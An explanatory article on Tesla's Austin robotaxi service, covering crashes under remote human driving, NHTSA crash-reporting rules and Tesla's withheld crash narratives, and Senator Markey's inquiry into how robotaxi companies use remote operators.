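# Tesla robotaxi crashes under remote human control: what the unredacted federal reports show

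## Tesla's robotaxi service and the people who help its cars from a distance

The electric-car maker Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Customers hail a car through an app, and software drives it. In many of the cars, a Tesla employee called a safety monitor rides along, ready to intervene. Other employees work remotely and can advise a car or drive it themselves. Tesla has to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In May 2026, TechCrunch reporter Sean O'Kane found at least two crashes in those reports in which a remote employee had been driving (O'Kane, 2026, *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*).

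Tesla launched the service in South Austin on Sunday 22 June 2025, using the Model Y, an ordinary Tesla sport utility vehicle. Reuters' *Tesla launches 1st robotaxis in Austin amid safety concerns* (2025) called the launch a small-scale test of carefully monitored cars. S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* reported about ten cars and a flat fare of $4.20. The cars ran from six in the morning to midnight, with limits in bad weather. Tesla had invited the riders, largely from among its prominent online supporters, so the first accounts of the rides come from a friendly audience.

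Tesla may have used remote drivers from the start. The American Bazaar, a minor outlet, reported at the launch that Tesla was in some cases using remote drivers and chase cars (staffed cars that follow a robotaxi) as backup. That report alone is weak evidence, but the earlier of the two crashes under remote driving happened in July 2025, within six weeks of the service's opening.

### Where the safety monitor sat

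A monitor in the passenger seat has much less control over the car than one in the driver's seat, who has a steering wheel and pedals. Where the monitor sat therefore matters in any crash that a monitor might have prevented.

Smart Cities Dive reported that at the launch a monitor sat in the passenger seat on every ride and that Tesla did not allow riders into the driver's seat, which stayed empty. Livestreams showed monitors gripping a handle on the right side of their seat. Engadget guessed in *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* that the handle held emergency controls, but could not confirm it. The American Bazaar wrote of a "kill switch", a control that stops the car.

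On 1 September 2025 Tesla extended the service to highways and put some monitors behind the wheel. In a statement quoted by ArenaEV, Tesla said it did so only for trips that included highway driving, as a "self-imposed cautious first step". In *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat*, the electric-vehicle news site Electrek suspected that the timing was tied to regulation, since a Texas law on driverless vehicles took effect the same day. Gizmodo added that the ride-hailing permit Tesla had obtained that summer did not cover driverless operation. The date fits either explanation, but if the law had been the whole reason, one would expect a monitor behind the wheel on every trip, and Tesla said it made the change only for highway trips.

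Later coverage of the two crashes seems to conflict with this history. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, which draws on TechCrunch, puts a safety monitor "behind the wheel" in both, with no passengers on board. One of the crashes happened in July 2025, when contemporary reports have monitors in the passenger seat. These accounts could both be right, because the launch reports describe rides with customers and Tesla may have seated its monitors differently when a car ran empty. Engadget may also have used "behind the wheel" loosely to mean that somebody was in the car. EVwire, introducing its archive of the crash descriptions, wrote of monitors "present inside the vehicles" in most cases. So a Tesla employee was on board in the July 2025 crash, but may not have had access to a brake pedal.

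### Cars without monitors, and two more cities

Musk promised through the autumn of 2025 that the safety monitors would be gone by the end of the year, according to Electrek. The first rides without a monitor came in late January 2026, according to *Tesla starts robotaxi rides without a safety monitor in Austin* (Awan, 2026). A rider's video cited by The Drive showed at least one chase car travelling with the robotaxi. Tesla added cars without monitors to the Austin fleet on a limited basis, according to *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a blog post by the vendor BASENOR.

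Dallas and Houston followed in April 2026, each with a very small service area. The fleet still had only about 26 active cars that spring, with 16 in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston, according to figures that Electrek (2026) took from Robotaxi Tracker, a count not published by Tesla. Tesla had started with "about a dozen" cars, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

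### What the software does, and why a car gets stuck

The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, whose standard J3016 sorts it into levels from 0 to 5. The standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines an automated driving system, or ADS, as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes watching the road and responding to what happens there, as well as steering, braking and accelerating. A system that steers and brakes while a person has to keep watch is a Level 2 driver-assistance system. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as an ADS.

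When a Level 3 system reaches its limits, a person must be ready to take over on request, but a Level 4 system has no such person to rely on. It drives within set conditions, such as one part of a city, certain hours and decent weather, and if it fails or the conditions change, it must bring the car to a safe stop by itself. SAE International calls this stop a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. In one of the standard's examples, a car in a city centre has a system failure, switches on its hazard flashers, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. A car that simply stops in its own path also meets the definition.

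A Level 4 car can therefore still get stuck, because the level describes risk and doesn't guarantee that the car will finish every trip. The summary wording in the September 2026 revision of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* is clearer on this than the older text: at Level 4, human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk". But a robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane with a customer in the back is a nuisance even if nobody is in danger, and somebody has to get it moving.

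Often a person can easily judge the obstacle. In another example from the 2021 standard, a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A person looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, argued in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls for advice might be a cost problem, since each one takes up a worker's time, but not a safety problem. He would worry about a car whose software misreads the scene and that drives on when it should have called.

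### Advice or control

Koopman's argument holds when a person advises the car, but not when the person takes the controls. J3016 has separated the two since its 2021 revision. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible, told SAE International (2021) that this was one of the thorniest issues in the revision. She gave the example of a robotaxi blocked by a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. The robotaxi stops and signals a person in an operations centre.

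That person can provide remote assistance by sending instructions, such as a path around the parked vehicle. The ADS still steers, controls the speed, and remains responsible for detecting an oncoming car and braking for it. Alternatively, the person can do remote driving, which means watching the camera images and steering along the path with a joystick linked wirelessly to the car's steering and brakes. The remote driver can overrule the ADS on steering and speed, and has to notice the oncoming car in the images and brake for it through the link.

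Remote assistance and remote driving can look identical to a bystander, but they fail differently. If a remote assistant gives bad advice, the automated driving system (ADS) is still monitoring the road and has a chance to stop before the car hits something. With a remote driver, safety depends on what the cameras show, how quickly the video and commands travel, and the driver's skill. SAE International says in the 2021 standard that remote driving "is not driving automation".

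Remote driving is often called teleoperation. SAE International avoids that word because writers use it inconsistently, sometimes for advice as well as control. Tesla's crash reports use "teleoperator" for the person who drives the car remotely. "Remote operator" is a broader term for a worker who either advises or drives.

Wendling said in the interview that a car that uses remote drivers no longer belongs at Level 4. In her example, a car that needs a remote driver is at Level 3, while one that needs only instructions is at Level 4. The standard seems to leave more room. It assigns levels by the roles that the design gives to the human and the system, and it allows a person to take over a Level 4 car in some circumstances, provided the car does not depend on this to stay safe. On that reading, a company could keep the Level 4 label if its software made every safe stop and a remote driver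 took over only afterwards, to move a car that was already standing still.

### The duty to report a crash

NHTSA learns of robotaxi crashes mainly through an order it first issued in 2021 and has amended three times. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says that the manufacturers and operators the agency has named must report crashes, and private owners need not. An "operator" here is the company running the cars, not a worker at a screen. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025, six days before Tesla's first rides. It counts a prototype as an automated driving system (ADS) if the finished product is meant to be one, whether or not a safety operator is present, so a company that puts a monitor in the car must still follow the stricter rules for automated driving.

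A company must report a crash on a public road if the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over, and if the crash was serious enough. It must report within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside an ordinary motor vehicle. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the company expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. Even below that amount, the company must report a crash if its car struck another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved, so a robotaxi scraping a fence at walking pace counts.

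Under the 30-second rule, the order covers a crash in which a remote driver takes over from the ADS and hits something a few seconds later, even though a human was in control. If the remote driver had been in control for a full minute, with the ADS off throughout, the order does not appear to require a report. Nothing suggests that Tesla has used this gap, but the reports may not include every crash that happened under remote driving.

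Each report is a form made up mostly of coded fields, which record details such as the vehicle's make and model, the month, the type of road and what the car hit. It also includes a narrative, a free-text description of what happened before, during and after the crash. The two crashes under remote driving became known through these narratives. The company fills in the whole form itself. NHTSA adds a few identifying numbers and removes personal details and anything the company has claimed as confidential, but publishes the rest unchanged. A first report may be incomplete, because the deadline runs from when the company hears of a crash, whether or not it has checked the facts. A company that fails to report fully or truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

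## July 2025 to April 2026: crash reports with the descriptions withheld

Until May 2026, Tesla withheld the narrative in every robotaxi crash report it filed. The coded fields were public, so anyone could see that a car had hit something in Austin in a given month, but not how the crash happened. NHTSA's rules allow this, although the agency seems to have intended a narrower use.

### What a company can withhold

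NHTSA presumes that crash reports are public. In its Standing General Order, the agency reasons that most of the information in them is already widely available from police and its own crash databases, so companies have no secret to protect. A company may claim only three items as confidential business information: the version of its automation, the narrative of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD, the conditions its software is meant for) when it crashed.

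The company claims confidentiality on the online report form, which has a box beside each of the three fields. For the version and the ODD, ticking the box hides the whole answer. For the narrative, the company must also bracket the words it considers confidential, and the public copy omits only those words. If the company ticks the box but forgets the brackets, the claim is invalid and NHTSA may publish the text. The company must also email NHTSA's Chief Counsel a letter justifying the claim, with a certificate and both complete and redacted copies of the report, so NHTSA always has the full narrative.

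In the order, NHTSA tells companies that their confidentiality claims should be "narrowly tailored" and warns that a request does not guarantee confidentiality, which the Chief Counsel decides. A company that brackets every narrative from beginning to end is hard to reconcile with that instruction, but the form does not prevent it.

These rules are older than the 2025 amendment of the order. Jones Day's *Hands Off No More* (2021), a law firm's guide to the original order, lists the same three fields. The amendment mostly cut paperwork. Companies no longer have to report every minor crash of an automated car, or file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. NHTSA also removed some fields from the form and gave companies five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that agency staff often took several days to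 follow up on a report anyway, and that most companies contact the agency directly after a noteworthy crash. The agency expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. The amendment didn't change how easily companies can withhold a narrative, but a missing narrative probably matters more now that the form has fewer coded fields.

### One crash as the public saw it

Late in 2025, Electrek's *Tesla reports another Robotaxi crash* listed the eight robotaxi crashes then on record, including a collision with a fixed object in July. The table gives the main public entries for the July crash. The speed comes from a later list in Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

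| Field | Public entry |
|---|---|
| Report number | 13781-11459 |
| Month | July 2025 |
| City | Austin, Texas |
| Speed | 8 mph |
| Crash with | Other fixed object |
| Worst injury | Minor, without hospitalization |
| Narrative | Redacted, may contain confidential business information |

A reader could work out from these entries that a slow-moving robotaxi had hit something stationary and that someone was slightly hurt, but not what the object was, who was hurt or who was steering. When Tesla released the narrative in May 2026, it disclosed that a remote driver had taken over. Until then, most people would have assumed that Tesla's software had failed to notice an obstacle.

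Tesla reported that the automated driving system (ADS) was engaged in the crash, but that entry did not show who was driving either. Under the 30-second rule, the ADS counts as engaged even if a person has just taken over, and NHTSA also counts a failed attempt to switch the system on. The entry would therefore have been the same whether the software or a remote driver was driving when the car hit the object. Even a reader who remembered the launch report about remote drivers serving as backup could not have connected them with this crash.

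Sometimes the missing narrative made a coded field useless as well. For a crash in October 2025, Tesla listed what the car had hit as "Other, see Narrative" but withheld the narrative.

By February 2026 the count had reached 14 crashes, all with their narratives withheld. Tesla had also revised an earlier report to add an injury that required hospital treatment, according to an Electrek article quoted in *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (DSHR's Blog, 2026). NHTSA wants companies to correct the injury entry in serious crashes when they learn more, so the change is not by itself a sign of bad faith. But readers could see only that the injury was worse than Tesla had first reported. They couldn't tell who was hurt or whether the robotaxi was to blame. Electrek was estimating crash rates from the counts alone, though it conceded that some of the crashes might not have been Tesla's fault.

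### Tesla's case for withholding

Tesla gave its reasons for withholding crash details in a lawsuit over Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, the driver-assistance systems in customer-owned Teslas. The Washington Post had sued NHTSA in 2024 for records of crashes involving those systems. In early June 2025, a few weeks before the robotaxi launch, Tesla asked the judge to rule against the newspaper, arguing that it "would suffer financial and economic harm" from disclosure, according to a filing quoted in Electrek's *Tesla admits it would ‘suffer financial harm’*. The same three confidential fields apply to robotaxi reports, and Tesla withheld its robotaxi narratives on the same legal ground.

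Tesla said disclosure would harm it because competitors who knew which software version was running in each crash could count the crashes per version and work out how fast Tesla was improving. Eddie Gates, Tesla's director for field reliability engineering, added in a declaration to the court that competitors could learn how Tesla finds and examines crashes and when its cars send back data. They could also find weak points in Tesla's features and use that knowledge to improve their own.

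Tesla was also worried about its reputation. *Elon Musk’s Tesla Cries ‘Competitive Harm’ Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* (Hurd, 2025) quotes the company's argument that crash reports may reflect only preliminary investigations, and that competitors might draw mistaken conclusions from them and promote their own technology at Tesla's expense. Tesla noted that NHTSA, the defendant in the case, agreed.

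The argument is plausible for the version field, since a tally of crashes by version would give a competitor a rough record of Tesla's progress. It is weaker for the narratives, which can describe where a car was going and what it hit without mentioning a software version or how Tesla collects data. If they do mention these, Tesla can redact those words and publish the rest. Readers might draw mistaken conclusions from the narratives, but people who had only the coded fields already had to guess. The argument is especially weak for crashes under remote driving, because a person was driving. The narrative of such a crash might show that the software had needed help, but it would give a competitor little to copy.

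On 25 March 2026 a federal judge in Washington nevertheless ruled that NHTSA could withhold both the narratives and the software versions in Tesla's driver-assistance reports. The Post had sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a federal agency's records but exempts confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that commercial information counts as confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Mealey's' *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) gives competitive harm as the reason for the ruling. The Post had pointed out that drivers can look up their own software version on the car's touchscreen or in a phone app, but the judge did not think this made the combined data public.

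The judge allowed NHTSA to withhold Tesla's crash narratives but found that it had not justified withholding Tesla's ODD entries or the information it had redacted from other manufacturers' reports, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a digest of rulings on public records. The judge reasoned in part that NHTSA had "routinely" granted Tesla's requests for confidentiality, so Tesla had reasonably come to rely on that confidentiality. This is somewhat circular, since NHTSA's past secrecy about the narratives became a reason to let it continue. The ruling did not prevent Tesla from publishing the narratives itself, and within weeks Tesla released those for its robotaxis.

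### Competitors that published, and the critics

Tesla was the only company running automated cars that withheld all its crash narratives, according to Electrek. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, described its crashes in detail, often over several paragraphs. So did Amazon's Zoox and the smaller operators Avride and May Mobility. These companies compete with one another as well as with Tesla, and a competitor could study their crashes as easily as Tesla's. Their disclosures make it hard to believe that a robotaxi company can't publish its narratives and remain competitive, though they may have accepted some competitive harm because they valued public trust more.

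Critics mainly complained that nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could learn from the crashes. In spring 2026 NHTSA invited comments on renewing the reporting programme and received fourteen. One came from Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products and campaigns for buyers. Its *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) supported the renewal but objected that companies could redact critical details. It argued that narratives help safety researchers and the public understand how a crash happened. The web version, *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, also cited a survey in which 89% of Americans wanted companies to have to report self-driving collisions to regulators. The survey gives less support to the case against redaction, because Tesla was reporting its crashes to the regulator and the dispute was over what the public could read.

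In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it let Tesla redact crash details. They called Tesla the only company that regularly did so. By then Tesla had released its robotaxi narratives, and the senators were writing mainly about Full Self-Driving in customers' cars, but their main objection applies to both kinds of report. They argued that NHTSA appears able to reject Tesla's confidentiality claims and has chosen not to, because its website gives the Chief Counsel the job of deciding whether redacted information is really confidential. The court case largely supports them, since the judge found that NHTSA had granted Tesla's requests "with few exceptions".

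### NHTSA's audit of late reports

NHTSA was also examining whether Tesla filed its crash reports on time and in full. On 19 August 2025 it opened an audit query, its standard check on whether a company is meeting its legal duties. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) says the agency had found numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning about the crash. Tesla had sent many in a single batch and the others bit by bit. It blamed a problem in its data collection, which it told NHTSA it had fixed.

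The audit covered both driver-assistance and self-driving cars, as *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems* (Shepardson, 2025) reported, but the late reports appear to be about customers' cars. NHTSA listed more than 120 of them by number, and none of the eight robotaxi crashes that Electrek tabulated is among them. All the late reports have lower numbers than the earliest of the eight. The audit is therefore not evidence that Tesla reported its robotaxi crashes late.

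The audit raises the question of whether Tesla's crash record is complete. On 10 October NHTSA sent Tesla its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), addressed to Eddie Gates, who had also written the declaration for the court. NHTSA asked when Tesla first learned of each crash, which system outages had affected its reporting since August 2021, and whether any data source might still be incomplete. Early information suggested that faulty communication with modules in the cars had delayed some reports. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that, according to a newspaper article, had killed four people and that Tesla attributed to a drunk driver.

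A communication fault like that is less likely to keep Tesla from learning of a robotaxi crash, because nearly every robotaxi in 2025 carried an employee who could report a collision. With a customer's car, Tesla may depend on the data the car sends back.

Tesla sent NHTSA an initial response on 21 November, the day it was due, and asked the agency to keep the marked parts confidential "in perpetuity". Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) repeats the argument about competitors and adds that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear the brand. It also cites NHTSA's long history of treating such material as confidential, and a court weighed much the same consideration in Tesla's favour four months later. *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla's Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Tesla had made a similar request before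 the launch, asking NHTSA to keep the company's answers to questions about the robotaxi programme confidential.

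## February to March 2026: Tesla tells a senator that its staff can drive the cars

Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate committee responsible for transportation, asked seven companies how they use remote workers. On 26 March 2026, the day after the court ruling on Tesla's driver-assistance reports, Tesla told him that its employees can drive a robotaxi remotely. It did not tell him that two of its cars had already crashed under remote driving, and it was still withholding the narratives of those crashes.

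### Fourteen questions for seven companies

Markey (2026) sent his letters on 3 February to Tesla, Waymo, Zoox, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and the driverless-truck company Aurora, asking each to answer 14 questions by 17 February. He asked what remote workers may do, whether they ever drive a vehicle, how often they step in, and how long the delay is between worker and vehicle. He also asked for a description of every crash or near miss in which remote help played a part, and for copies of the companies' internal policies. The remaining questions covered the workers' location, licences, sobriety and training, as well as cybersecurity and record-keeping.

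Markey argued that the public knew very little about these workers and that few laws applied to them. He wrote that only Florida required them to be in the United States, and that no federal or state law explicitly required them to be sober on duty. He worried that hostile actors could more easily seize an overseas centre, and that a worker looking at outdated camera images might give unsafe advice.

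The senator assumed, even in his letter to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that remote workers do not control the steering, brakes or accelerator. But he added that in practice it can be hard to distinguish driving from giving very specific instructions, and he asked each company whether its workers ever "tele-drive".

Aurora and Waymo replied on the day of the deadline. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and Markey's office later published all seven companies' replies in the same file. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox replied on 3 March. Tesla replied last, more than five weeks after the deadline and five days before Markey published his findings.

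### From a request for help to direct control

Karen Steakley, a public policy director at Tesla, signed the company's letter. She wrote that Tesla designed its automated driving system (ADS) to drive safely in common and uncommon situations without remote help, and that employees step in only when the ADS or a rider asks. She did not mention safety monitors, although according to Electrek, a monitor had asked for help before each of the two Austin crashes.

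A request goes into a queue, and Tesla's software assigns it to a remote operator. Operators cannot connect to cars at will, and they must pass a hardware-based identity check before each connection. If a rider has asked for help, the operator can talk to the rider over two-way audio. If the request came from the ADS, the operator can send the car guidance or change its path. This still counts as remote assistance as long as the ADS is driving.

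The operator can also send single commands, such as changing the destination or a waypoint (a point the route must pass through), locking or unlocking the doors, or rebooting a system. A "nudge" command moves the car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. This is brief remote driving if the operator has to watch for obstacles during the movement, but Tesla did not explain whether the operator or the ADS does so.

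If nothing else works, the operator can take direct control. Tesla called this "the final escalation maneuver" and said it is used rarely and is always limited in scope and duration. The operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the ADS grants access. The system then caps the speed at 10 mph. Tesla said it allows remote driving so that when a robotaxi stops in a bad place, an operator can move it without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla field worker to arrive. This is useful because a car stuck in a traffic lane can cause a crash.

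Tesla listed more safeguards in its answer on cybersecurity. The car must be stationary when direct control begins. Before the car accepts any commands, the system checks the connection quality and the health of the car's own systems. It also limits acceleration and speed, and may block some functions depending on the situation. The stationary start doesn't quite match the 2 mph limit Tesla gave earlier in the letter. Perhaps the rule requires a full stop but the software tolerates a slow roll, but Tesla did not explain the difference.

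These safeguards govern how remote driving begins and how fast the car can go. As Tesla described them, none would stop the car from hitting something. Tesla did not say whether the ADS can still brake for an obstacle while an operator is driving, or what the car does if the connection fails during the drive. The speed cap would not have prevented the Austin crashes, which happened at 8 and 9 mph according to Electrek. Tesla gave no date for its rules, so they may have been introduced after the July 2025 crash.

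### The people at the controls

Tesla employs all its remote operators directly. They work in Austin and in Palo Alto, California, where a second centre backs up the Austin service. Each must have held a US driving licence for at least three years and must keep a clean driving record. Tesla checks applicants' criminal and driving histories and requires them to pass a drug test. It also tests operators for drugs and alcohol at random, on suspicion and after accidents.

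Trainees learn in a classroom and behind the wheel, then practise on simulations of real cases until a team lead approves them. Tesla looks for people who have worked in ride-hailing or have other in-vehicle experience. Operators work at most five days in a row. A typical day has seven and a half hours of active work, two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch. Tesla has software to detect inattention, and operators who report fatigue do not have to continue.

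These conditions are not unusual in the industry. Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, and May Mobility's get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. But Tesla's operators have a harder job to learn, because they may also have to drive. Tesla did not say how long its training course lasts or how much of it operators spend driving remotely. Motional said its course lasts about 60 days, even though it does not have to teach remote driving.

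### The questions Tesla skipped

Tesla answered Markey's questions in order but skipped four: 1(c) on how often remote workers step in, 1(f) on latency, 2 on crashes and near misses, and 4 on internal policies. It did not list these omissions. At the end of the letter, it wrote that some answers would reveal trade secrets and confidential practices, and offered to discuss other ways of meeting Markey's concerns. Tesla also gave no staff numbers for either centre, although Markey had asked for them in a question it did answer.

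The most serious omission concerns crashes. Markey had asked about any crash to which remote help had contributed, "whether through advice, instruction, or operator override". The crashes of July 2025 and January 2026 fit that description. Tesla did not deny that such crashes had happened, but its letter described remote driving as rare, slow and tightly limited, and gave readers no reason to suspect that two crashes had already happened under remote control. Protecting trade secrets is as weak a reason for leaving out these crashes as it is for withholding their narratives.

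Like Tesla, Waymo and May Mobility refused to answer some questions. Both companies said their answers to questions 1(c), 2 and 4 were confidential business information. Asked about crashes, Aurora repeated that its staff only give advice, but did not say whether bad advice had ever contributed to a crash. Only Motional stated plainly that remote help had played no part in any crash or near miss.

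Waymo's refusal to answer hid less than Tesla's, however, because Waymo publishes its crash narratives. Zoox also publishes its narratives, and it told Markey that they would include any role remote staff had played. Narratives are not a full substitute for an answer, because NHTSA's order does not cover near misses, but Tesla was giving the public neither narratives nor an answer.

None of the seven gave a rate in answer to question 1(c). In asking for one, Markey had pointed out that a former Waymo worker reportedly described intervening about 30 times a day, yet Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements (when a person takes over or the system hands over control) in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two figures may cover different events, but outsiders cannot check that without better data.

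Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because the software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent replies. May Mobility objected that companies have no standard way to count sessions, so the figures would not be comparable. Both arguments have some force for advice but are much weaker for direct control, which has a clear beginning and end. Tesla logs all remote actions and audits selected sessions every week, so it could presumably have counted the times an operator drove a car, but it gave no number and used only the word "rare".

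Tesla did answer part of Markey's question 4 elsewhere in the letter, where it gave limits on speed and on the state of the vehicle. It did not say how many cars one operator handles or what its procedures are for a failed connection.

### Markey's report

On 31 March Markey's office published the replies together with a report. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) lists five main findings, which draw on the letters and on follow-up correspondence:

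1. All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote workers help their vehicles.
2. Only Waymo uses remote workers overseas.
3. Only Waymo has a substantial share of remote workers without a US driving licence.
4. Latency varies between companies, each of which seems to decide for itself how much is safe.
5. Every company claimed that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but a case involving a Waymo car and a school bus casts doubt on this.

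Tesla's remote driving comes up only in the discussion of the first of the five findings. Markey's office called Tesla's silence on frequency "especially concerning" there, both because Tesla's operators can drive at up to 10 mph and because Tesla has a history of misleading customers with names like "Full Self-Driving", so the public may doubt that its robotaxis drive themselves. The first reason is stronger because it relies on what Tesla had just disclosed.

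Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also did not mention Tesla's disclosure that its staff could drive the cars. It covered Waymo's staff in the Philippines, whom Waymo's chief safety officer had acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 4 February. Engadget mentioned Tesla's disclosure to lawmakers when it covered the two Austin crashes in May.

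In a letter sent the same day as the report, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote operations. He conceded that remote workers are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced a bill that would set standards for latency and for the location and qualifications of remote workers, and require companies to report on their operations. The announcement included no limit on remote driving.

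### Six companies whose staff do not drive

The other six companies told Markey that their remote staff never drive the vehicles, and several wrote that their vehicles make it impossible. May Mobility's agents have no access to the systems that control steering, speed and braking. Motional's ADS cannot hand over driving to a remote worker, and Aurora designed its trucks so that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate them remotely. If an Aurora truck asks for help and nobody responds, it should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

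These companies still have to deal with stuck cars. When a Motional car meets an unusual obstacle, it stops and sends a remote agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another path, and the car follows the path only if its software rates it as safe. If that fails, the car stays put and Motional may send someone to it. About 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by early 2026. Motional attributes the fall to better software, though these percentages don't measure how often its cars need help overall.

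Waymo wrote that it had never used remote driving, but it has built one tool that is close to it. If a car stops on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. The tool resembles Tesla's nudge more than Tesla's direct control, which allows five times the speed. Like Tesla, Waymo did not say whether its ADS checks for obstacles during the movement. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited Waymo's programme in 2025, and Waymo reported that the audit also examined whether its agents' work counts as remote assistance or remote driving.

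Waymo also gave enough figures to set a rough upper limit on how much help its cars receive. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, which provide over 400,000 paid trips a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock amount to 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per trip even if they were always busy. Nobody can make the same estimate for Tesla without knowing how many operators it has.

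### Reported latency

Markey's office collected the figures in the table from the letters and later correspondence. They are in milliseconds (ms), or thousandths of a second, and most are one-way delays.

| Company | Can remote staff drive? | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not published | Not published |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms from agent to car | Not published |
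| Nuro | No | 200 ms | Not published |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not published | Not published |
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for the Philippines | Not published |
| Zoox | No | Not published | 333 ms |

The figures are hard to compare because Waymo's are medians, while Nuro described its total delay in its letter as "a few hundred milliseconds". Markey had asked how long a person takes to begin dealing with a request, and how long the car then takes to carry out an instruction, but most of the companies gave only the time that data takes to travel. At Waymo, the whole exchange takes seconds because the agent has to look at the scene and choose a response.

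A delay of this size probably matters less for remote assistance, where the ADS is still monitoring the road, than for remote driving. Markey's office compared the figures with a 300 ms threshold from a 2019 conference paper on remote driving by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, and acknowledged that nobody had established a dangerous level of delay for remote assistance. So the threshold applied most directly to Tesla, which had given no figure. Waymo told Markey that it avoids remote driving because the practice is much more sensitive to latency. That argument is sound, although Waymo competes with Tesla and had an interest in making it.

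Markey and Waymo also disagreed about distance. Waymo wrote that the route through the network matters more than the mileage, since its two US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replied that latency from the Philippines is two-thirds higher. Distance within the United States seems to make little difference, which would also apply to Tesla's operators in Palo Alto, but operating from the Philippines adds about a tenth of a second.

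### Wrong advice at a school bus

Remote assistance can also go wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety changes, described the incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

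The bus had stopped to pick up pupils shortly before eight in the morning, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic to stop for such a bus. The Waymo car, which was empty and coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

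Markey's office used the case to challenge the companies' assurances that their software would reject dangerous advice. The case is good evidence that the software does not always do so. Most of the companies' examples involved a car rejecting a suggested path because something was in the way. In this case, the agent answered a factual question, and the car had stopped for a signal, with no reported obstacle in its lane. When the software requests help because its own assessment is uncertain, it is also poorly equipped to detect a wrong answer.

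Markey's office also wondered whether the agent lacked a US licence or had seen outdated images because of a slow connection. Neither seems likely, because the agent was in Michigan, where Waymo has one of its US centres, and the stop arms were still out when the car set off, so even an image a fraction of a second old would have shown them. The case therefore does little to support Markey's objection to overseas staff. The agent may have misread the scene, but the NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its account in March.

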